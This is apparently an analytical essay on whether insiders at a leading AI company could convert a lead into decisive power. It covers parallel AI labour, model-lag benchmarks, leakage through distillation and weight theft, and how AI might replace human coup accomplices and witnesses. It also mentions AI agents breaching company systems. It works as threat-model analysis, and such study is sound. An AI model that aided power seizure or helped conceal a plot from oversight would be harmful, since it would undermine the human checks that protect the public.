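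However, the copies can do this much only if the work divides into separate tasks. A single copy does 2.5 years of work in three months, so if each step in a line of reasoning depends on the one before, the company gets 2.5 years of thinking, however many copies it runs. If the work has to wait for concrete to harden or a court to rule, the company gets only three months of progress.

More chips therefore give the company more labour-years but no extra sequential thinking, unless it uses them to run each copy of the AI faster. Only a longer lead gives it more time for physical processes that chips can't speed up.

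### Discounts

The 250,000 figure is an upper limit, because many copies working together get less done than the same number working on unrelated tasks. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that this would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If the square-root relationship held over a wider range, 100 times the compute would make research only ten times as fast. The loss should be much smaller for work that needs little coordination, such as checking thousands of unrelated programs for flaws.

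A large gain in one kind of labour also does little if other parts of the job don't speed up. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a company with 30 AI coders for every human researcher, each 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. That is 900 times as much coding labour as the researchers could supply themselves. They guess that writing code would become about 100 times as fast, but that AI software would improve only about five times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

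Errors do more harm when nobody can detect them. If a computer can check the results, then at a success rate of 46 percent, like that of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks, each success takes about 2.2 attempts, and 250,000 labour-years produce 115,000 years of useful work. That figure is too high, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks. If nobody can check the results, errors accumulate. A plan with 20 steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, has a 36 percent chance of being right throughout.

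People therefore have to supervise some of the work. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI researchers who divide their time between running experiments, judging them and overseeing agents. In the model, AI improves much more slowly at telling whether a good test score reflects real value, because that is hard to measure. This assumption delays the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, from June 2027 to February 2029.

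The need for supervision limits a small group more than a company. If each labour-year needs just one hour of human checking, 250,000 labour-years would occupy 500 people full-time for three months. Ten people could check only 5,000 labour-years in that time.

Insiders also have to share the company's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make its AI more capable and 19 percent to serve customers, while 7 percent is idle. If all its compute could run 100,000 copies of the AI, an insider who secretly used the idle part would get 17,500 labour-years in three months. A chief executive could take the research share too and get much more, but the company would then stop improving its AI.

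With the idle compute and a 46 percent success rate, the total falls to about 8,000 labour-years of useful work, of which ten people could check 5,000. Those 5,000 labour-years are 2 percent of the original figure, but they equal what 20,000 skilled people would do in three months. Few groups of ten have ever been able to direct that much work.

### What the follower's AI does in the same months

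These labour-years give the leader an advantage only if others can't do similar work at the same time. For example, if a rival runs 50,000 copies of an equally good model, it does 125,000 labour-years of work while the leader does 250,000. The leader has twice as much AI labour even though its calendar lead is zero.

Parrack thinks the American advantage over China is mostly in compute. The United States leads by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much compute, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers even if Chinese models were just as good. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China. The gap between individual companies can be just as wide. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as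 much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. That separation also limits what insiders at one American company can do. Their nearest rival is usually another American company with plenty of its own chips, so most of the national advantage isn't theirs.

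Labour-years are harder to compare when the models differ in skill. A weaker model can sometimes compensate with more attempts or longer thinking, as o1's gains from extra computing power suggest. But if the follower's model can't do a task at all, its labour-years contribute nothing to that task, and counting them understates the leader's advantage. The count may overstate that advantage on easy tasks that both models do well.

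### Different measures for different tasks

Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that could give one group a decisive advantage, then finding a separate measure for each. A reader proposed control of more than half of the world's economic output as a rough upper limit on what a takeover would require, because anyone with that much could probably succeed by direct military force, without unusual persuasion or new weapons. An insider with a narrower aim would need far less, and the best measure depends on the task.

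Labour-years are a good measure for a mathematical proof, because many copies can try different approaches and a computer can reject the attempts that fail. If the proof needs a long series of ideas that each build on the last, the number of copies matters less and the model's speed matters more.

A cyber operation also starts with work that divides easily, because different copies can search different programs for flaws. But a flaw is useful only until someone repairs it, so the attacker's advantage depends on how much it can do before the defenders find and fix the same flaws. Parrack argues that a nine-to-one advantage in compute would let defenders run several AIs for every AI attacker. This helps only if the defenders have a comparable model and can install repairs quickly. Repairs were already the bottleneck after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. An insider who attacked before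 the defenders had the model would face much less resistance.

AI can speed up the design of a factory much more than its construction. Suppose a factory takes three years to design and two to build. AI that works ten times as fast could finish the design in under four months, but the whole project would still take about 2.3 years. When a three-month lead ended, the company would have a nearly finished design and no factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a similar problem for AI companies, whose projects take longer to produce a working product when they involve larger increases in computing power.

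Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a better yardstick for such work. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields like batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry would make in one calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't very worried about it think this number would be small. If they are right, even an enormous lead in labour-years would give insiders little physical power before others caught up.

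An election has a fixed date, so the timing of a lead can matter more than its length. In a country with 100 million voters, 250,000 labour-years would allow about five hours of work on each voter. But voters give politics limited attention, so most of those hours would probably be wasted. An opposing campaign with a slightly older public model could also contact every voter. The advantage would then depend on how much more persuasive the private model was, which neither months nor labour-years measure.

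## How fast AI secrets reach rivals

The value of a private model in any of these tasks depends on how soon others get a similar one. Rivals have usually matched released models within a few months to a year, and this is well documented. The evidence on models that companies keep to themselves is limited to scattered cases.

### How long released models stay ahead

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

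Companies stay ahead longer than their individual models. When o1 took the lead, it replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row before Google overtook it in March 2025. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The seven-week median is therefore better evidence of how often companies release models than of how fast rivals can match one.

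A more direct measure is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. Many of these comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

Epoch AI makes this comparison with its index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks distinguishes public tests from private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

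| Comparison | Period | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
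| Open and closed models on hacking, AISI | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The private benchmarks probably show a longer lag because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. CAISI found this pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. But on PortBench, an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

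Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models on a third party's servers, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up, and the same data can support four months or seven. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate among the top models. The private tests are probably the better guide for an insider who wants to do something that no benchmark covers.

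The sources disagree about the trend too. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. It warned that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Some reports give a difference in scores instead of a lag in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum.

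### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and many people concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of software that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites an American policy analyst who thought the gap had shrunk to weeks. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, estimated three to five months. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six.

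K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never got the target to run code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their results are closer to what a developer's own staff could do than to what a customer could.

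All these lags measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, whereas the calendar lead is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the calendar lead is longer if the leader is improving faster.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, estimated both gaps for K3. The backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers and projected that one would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its announcement, with a range across the two of 6.6 to 12.5 months. Extending a trend is much less certain than comparing existing models, but the most recent report is consistent with a longer lead. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote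 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### The lead of unreleased models

These comparisons include only models that companies have released or announced. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the real gap.

Holding models back can make a lead look smaller. Suppose a leading lab keeps its next model internal for two more months while a follower keeps releasing models. The follower appears to catch up, although the leader's research is as far ahead as before and its staff have gained two months' advantage over the public. scaling01 suspects that something like this explains K3's apparent success, because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back stronger models while the legal position was uncertain.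 This is speculation, since outsiders couldn't test those models, but the possibility makes a narrowing public gap weak evidence against an insider advantage.

No public index tracks the gap between internal and released models. The best-documented case is still Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for six weeks before the announcement. Adding those weeks to scaling01's estimate would put Chinese developers 8 to 14 months behind Anthropic's staff.

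Little evidence suggests that companies now keep models internal for longer than they used to. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic took 15 weeks with Mythos Preview, but that delay is counted from when staff got access, not from the end of a training stage, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

The clearer change is that, beyond the developer's own staff, some models now go only to selected organisations. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three models released this way in the first five months of 2026: Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. An outsider can know that such a model exists but have no way to use it.

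### How secrets get out

A rival might obtain a model's answers, the method for building it, or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Answers help a rival imitate the current model and methods help it build the next one, while a rival that obtains the weights has the model itself.

Companies publish much less about their methods than they once did. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training datasets. But rivals can learn a lot from seeing that a method works. OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that models do much better on hard problems if they learn to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, yet DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's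 benchmark scores 4.3 months later.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, which is known as distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar replies, or uses the leader's model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly traced such campaigns to Chinese developers. scaling01 points out that outsiders don't know how much these campaigns help, and that Chinese models might be improving quickly for other reasons, such as training aimed at popular benchmarks.

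Distillation requires access to a model, so rivals can't distill one that only staff can use. Safeguards also limit distillation, because a public model that refuses to write attacks gives a rival few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. If so, the safeguards on American models would help explain why K3 copied some skills better than others.

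When employees move to a rival, they take knowledge that the rival couldn't get from a model's answers, including which ideas failed. Courts in California, where many leading developers are based, generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* distinguishes what insiders know from their access to the newest models. People who change jobs take only the knowledge with them, which helps the rival build its next model but doesn't give it the one the leader's staff are using now.

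Espionage can expose both a company's plans and its technical methods. In October 2026, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Even if the accusation is true, a recording of executives would more likely reveal plans and release dates than enough technical detail to rebuild a model.

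The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The case is good evidence that AI agents can get into a leading developer's office systems, but it reveals little about how well the company protects its models, which it can guard separately.

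Stealing the weights would close the gap fastest. K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about two and a half days, so a company can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would fall behind again when the leader finished its next model.

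None of these precautions stops a rival from making the same discovery independently. The unreleased OpenAI mathematics model that Acharya and Delaney describe reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result at the same contest two days after OpenAI did, so OpenAI had no lasting lead over its closest competitor in that skill.

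### Whether automated research leaks less

If a company sells nothing and announces nothing, rivals can't distill its models and have little to imitate. Some people expect automated research to close most of the other channels through which secrets leak. AI systems don't resign or talk to friends at other companies, and the company can record everything they read and write. If they do the research, very few people need to know how the newest model works.

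How quickly a secret reaches rivals depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 10 percent chance per year of moving to a rival. If 1,000 researchers know it, about 50 of them will move within six months. If ten people know it, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them will move in that time. An automated AI company would have far fewer people who know its secrets than the industrial economy whose secrets Britain failed to keep at home.

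But each of those ten people becomes a more attractive target. A spy who once had to find the right researcher among hundreds would only need to bug the right conference room. AI workers can also leak in ways that people can't. The copies run from the same weights, so if an outsider tricks one copy into revealing information, the same trick may work on thousands. A company also can't assume that its agents will respect its security, since agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2026.

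Rivals will have AI attackers too, and the leader's better AI may not keep them out. Cathedral's agents got into the office systems of a company that had some of the best AI in the world. Tests of K3 give some support to the idea that the leader could defend itself with better AI, since K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test measured skill at attack, not how well a company with better AI could protect itself.

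The other main argument for a longer lead is that AI may speed up research more than it speeds up the spread of secrets. If AI makes the leader's research 100 times as fast, but secrets still spread only as fast as people change jobs and engineers take products apart, the secrets will be out of date by the time rivals learn them. The reply is that copying is also research, so a rival with good AI can do it faster too. The rival also usually has an easier task than the inventor because it starts with clues.

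Both arguments can be right, because copying has two stages. The secret has to get out, and then the rival has to reproduce the result. Suppose each stage takes six months at the old pace, and AI then makes the leader's research ten times as fast. The table shows how long a rival takes to copy a discovery, and how much progress the leader makes in the meantime, measured in months of work at the old pace.

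| How the secret gets out | Rival's research speed | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move, before either side has such AI (6 months) | Old pace | 12 months | 12 months |
| Staff move (6 months) | 10 times | 6.6 months | 66 months |
| Hackers steal the method (1 week) | 10 times | 0.8 months | 8 months |
| Hackers steal the method (1 week) | 2 times | 3.2 months | 32 months |

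If secrets keep spreading at a human pace, the rival falls much further behind even though its own AI is just as fast. If hackers can steal the method within a week, the rival does better than before automation, but only if its AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Automation therefore makes security against theft more important, because theft is one of the few ways of spreading secrets that can speed up along with the research.

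A company that keeps its best model for its staff could still expose the models it sells. If it always released models 15 weeks after its staff got them, and a rival could fully copy each one on the day it went on sale, the rival would never be more than 15 weeks behind.

Distillation doesn't seem to work very well. Moonshot's K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and beat it on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, though 37 days left little time for copying. The leader also decides what to sell and when. Two companies with similarly capable models may both have to sell their best ones to keep their customers, but a company that is well ahead can stop selling just as its lead becomes most useful, although it would lose revenue and its rivals would notice.

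## Whether one capability that works in many fields gives more leverage

Most historical secrets worked in one field. Britain read Enigma messages to learn where German submarines were going, but the method worked only on German ciphers. A secret dye recipe earns money only from people who want dyed cloth. By contrast, a capable AI model can write software, do research, plan a campaign, draft persuasive messages and analyse markets. An insider with such a model might gain an advantage in several fields at once, as Davidson and colleagues warn.

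### How breadth adds leverage

A capability that works in many fields lets its holder choose the least defended one. Suppose an insider wants a rival company's plans. A codebreaker can only attack the rival's encryption, but someone with a general model can also look for flaws in its software, send its staff convincing fake messages or piece the plans together from job adverts and planning applications. If five approaches each have an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a rival with equally good AI can strengthen all its defences.

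That calculation applies when any one approach is enough. When a goal needs success in several fields, breadth helps much less unless the AI is reliable in each. A plan that needs five kinds of work, each 80 percent likely to succeed, works only 33 percent of the time. A coup that combines planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons could fail because the AI is poor at one of them.

Profits from one field can also fund work in another. An insider could earn money from the model's market forecasts and use it to buy computing power to search for software flaws. A dye maker can also invest its profits in other fields, but it has to hire specialists for each one, while the insider can use the same model.

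In a case from July 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, human experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years, and the model found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly managed the project. At that price, a trading profit of $10 million would pay for 100 such projects, though many of them might find nothing.

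Finally, a countermeasure in one field doesn't stop an insider from using the capability in others. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its submarines, and Britain could not read their messages for about ten months. By contrast, if a stock exchange suspends an insider's account, the insider can still use the model to write software.

But relying on one model in many fields also creates a single point of failure. When American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, the affected customers lost it for every purpose at once. Opponents who can cut off an insider's access to the model or its chips therefore don't need a separate defence in each field, as they would against someone with several unrelated secrets.

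### Why electricity paid off slowly

Steam, electricity and computing were also useful in many fields, but their benefits took decades to arrive and didn't go mainly to their inventors. Economists call them general-purpose technologies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Ding rejects the older view that dominance in a few leading industries decides which countries become powerful. For example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts.

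In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with dynamos, which generate electricity, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had produced disappointing gains in productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, which quotes David's account, electric lighting and motors didn't reach 50 percent diffusion until the 1920s. David mainly blamed the slow electrification of factories. It wasn't profitable for owners to replace working plants built for steam or water power.

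Even factories that switched to electricity early often gained little, because many just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* compares American and British electrification and rejects a purely technological explanation of the American productivity surge of the 1920s. Both countries had electric motors, so the motors alone can't explain when each benefited.

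This history is a serious problem for the idea that a secret general-purpose technology gives its holders great economic power. A few people can't secretly reorganise thousands of workplaces. They can either sell the technology, which lets others benefit too, or keep it and gain only what their own organisation can do with it.

Like the argument from slow adoption, this one is weaker for insiders with narrow aims, because Ding is explaining the growth of whole countries over decades. Electricity also differed from AI because people had to supply everything else it needed, which economists call its complements. A dynamo couldn't redesign a factory or train an electrician. AI can supply some of its own complements, and the results of 2026 give some indication of which ones.

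### Cryptography and biology in 2026

In July, Anthropic announced the HAWK result and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both results, neither of which affects any system in use. A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the two "very different in quality", so the model's work may have been uneven even within cryptography.

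In November, Anthropic announced results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard lattice problems to protect data from future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that could in theory solve the problems behind both standards faster than any previously known method. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government two weeks before publication.

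The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the method doesn't threaten the standards in their present form. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the speed-up appears as each structured component of a lattice gets larger. The standards keep that size fixed at 256 and add more components to become stronger. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions in use. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far from practical. The panel expects the new attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

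The discovery is impressive mathematics, but an insider who had kept it secret would have had no way to use it yet. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. Someone who wanted to read protected messages would do better to look for flaws in the software around the encryption, which Mythos Preview had already done well. An insider whose AI works in both fields can try this route when the encryption is too strong to break.

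Anthropic's general models also produced results in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that scientists asked agents running Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around a particular kind of enzyme. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed a row of repeats beside an unusual enzyme, compared it with known systems and searched the literature before reporting it.

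Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's scientists showed in laboratory tests that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but they had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it can edit genes.

Others dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports Anthropic's response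 that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records.

The dispute affects what the case implies about the value of a model that works in many fields. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. If their judgement was essential, an insider without such colleagues would get much less from the same model. The HAWK attack is better evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise, probably because checking an attack on a signature scheme is easier than recognising an important enzyme. If Mestre is right, a university team had already found the system without access to Anthropic's internal research, so a better model didn't give the company an exclusive discovery.

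### What AI still needs from outside

AI is best at supplying the skills that people had to learn for earlier technologies, and it can also supply some organisation. In the enzyme search, one agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. In the HAWK project, one agent dismissed the successful idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A company can start many teams of agents like these without hiring or training anyone.

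Some gaps in an AI's abilities close once it has the right tool. Luebbert's *Agents in biology* describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. After Luebbert's team added a program that retrieves the data in a fixed way, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Replacing a steam-powered factory took years, but a tool like this is only software, and a model that programs well might eventually write its own. An AI's weakness in a field may therefore disappear quickly if what it lacks is a digital tool.

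Physical equipment is harder to supply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that general models designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many modern drugs do. Some of the best designs attached several times more tightly than the best previously published result. But two outside firms had to make and test the proteins, and such testing still takes weeks.

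Using outside firms also makes secrecy harder, because the firms that test a design have to see it. Anthropic later built its own biology laboratory, which avoids that problem but takes time and money. The research group started in the spring of 2026 and announced the enzyme system on 23 September, so the 21.5-hour search took at most about 1 percent of that time. The group spent some of the rest setting itself up, as well as waiting for experiments. The laboratory handles only materials at the two lowest biosafety levels and no organisms that infect people, so a model good at every kind of biology could still test only some of its ideas there.

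Permits and trust depend on other people's decisions. In January, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the head of Anthropic's life sciences work, advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the American drug regulator on its own, according to R&D World. Even if a model did all the paperwork perfectly, the regulator would still decide whether to approve the drug, and patients would have to agree to take part in a trial. An insider who wants to sell a drug therefore has to reveal a lot about it and wait for those decisions.

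The evidence is thinnest for persuasion, political planning and finance. The successes in cryptography and biology came in fields where a proof, a program or a laboratory test can expose a wrong answer, but political plans can rarely be tested so quickly. Success can vary even between closely related tasks. For example, OpenAI's agents were good at checking training runs but mostly failed at complex work on the code that runs finished models. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system might still give an insider bad advice about how a parliament or an army will react.

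## Whether AI removes the need for human accomplices

The Manhattan Project needed an enormous workforce, and a government that wanted to rule the world with the bomb would have needed many more people to fly the aircraft, guard the stockpile and run the countries it defeated. These people would have limited what their leaders could do, because any of them could have refused an order, changed sides or revealed the plans. Even loyal helpers want something in return, such as money, a share of the power or a cause they can believe in.

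Human accomplices may want something in return or talk to a journalist. A capable AI model can do some of their work without either risk. If it could do all of it, an insider wouldn't need accomplices.

### Why coups depend on what soldiers expect

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which officers who want to be on the winning side act on what they expect one another to do. Older theories treated it as a battle, won by the stronger side, or as a kind of election, won by the more popular side. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose.

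In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament. Human soldiers can therefore stop a coup without refusing any orders, as long as its leaders think they might refuse.

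The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, and the plot collapsed once it became clear he had survived. In Turkey in 2016, plotters occupied a major television station, which should have helped them under Singh's theory, but the president spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach's cases suggest that the human check is stronger than Singh's theory implies, because plotters may have to overcome people's convictions as well as their expectations.

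Having many helpers may not matter much on the day of a coup. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents an economic model in which influence over the outcome comes from weapons, command and being close to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing. If that is right, a million AI agents in a data centre would not replace a few well-placed officers unless the agents controlled weapons or could influence the people who do. They could still help with planning beforehand and administration afterwards.

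### How the risk of exposure grows with numbers

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how likely a secret plot is to come out:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that someone exposes the plot within t years, N is the number of people who know about it, and p is the chance that each person exposes it in a given year. The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes the plot that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

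Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about it, and that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent after six years. This gives a p of about 4 in a million.

One of Grimes's examples is the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak. If they had all known, the chance of at least one leak in a year would have been 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^411,000, or 81 percent. The chance of exposure would have reached 95 percent after 3.68 years.

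The next table applies the formula to a single year, using Grimes's lowest and highest estimates of p. The highest, about 1 in 4,000, comes from a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in a year, lowest p | Chance of exposure in a year, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

The formula can't give more than 63 percent for the first year, however many people know, because Grimes treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. This mistake understates the risk for very large plots but hardly affects small ones, for which the risk is close to N × p × t.

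The values of p are a bigger problem. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes used only three cases, all of which were exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, so p may be too high. But Grimes also counted every employee of each organisation, which makes p too low. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be 100 times higher. The formula is therefore useful for showing how risk changes with the number of people involved, but its percentages are little better than guesses.

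Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three secrets was exposed by a conspirator. For example, Frederic Whitehurst, who reported fraud in the FBI laboratory where he worked, had taken no part in it. For an AI company, this means N should include everyone who could notice a plot, even if they would never have joined it. An executive who replaces a department with AI removes these witnesses along with any possible accomplices.

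Even a high chance of eventual exposure may not stop a plot that needs secrecy for only a few weeks. Ross (2022) writes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. In the past, few ambitious plots could stay that small, but AI might let many more do so. Replacing people who already know too much with AI wouldn't prevent them from revealing what they know.

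### Open and secret loyalty

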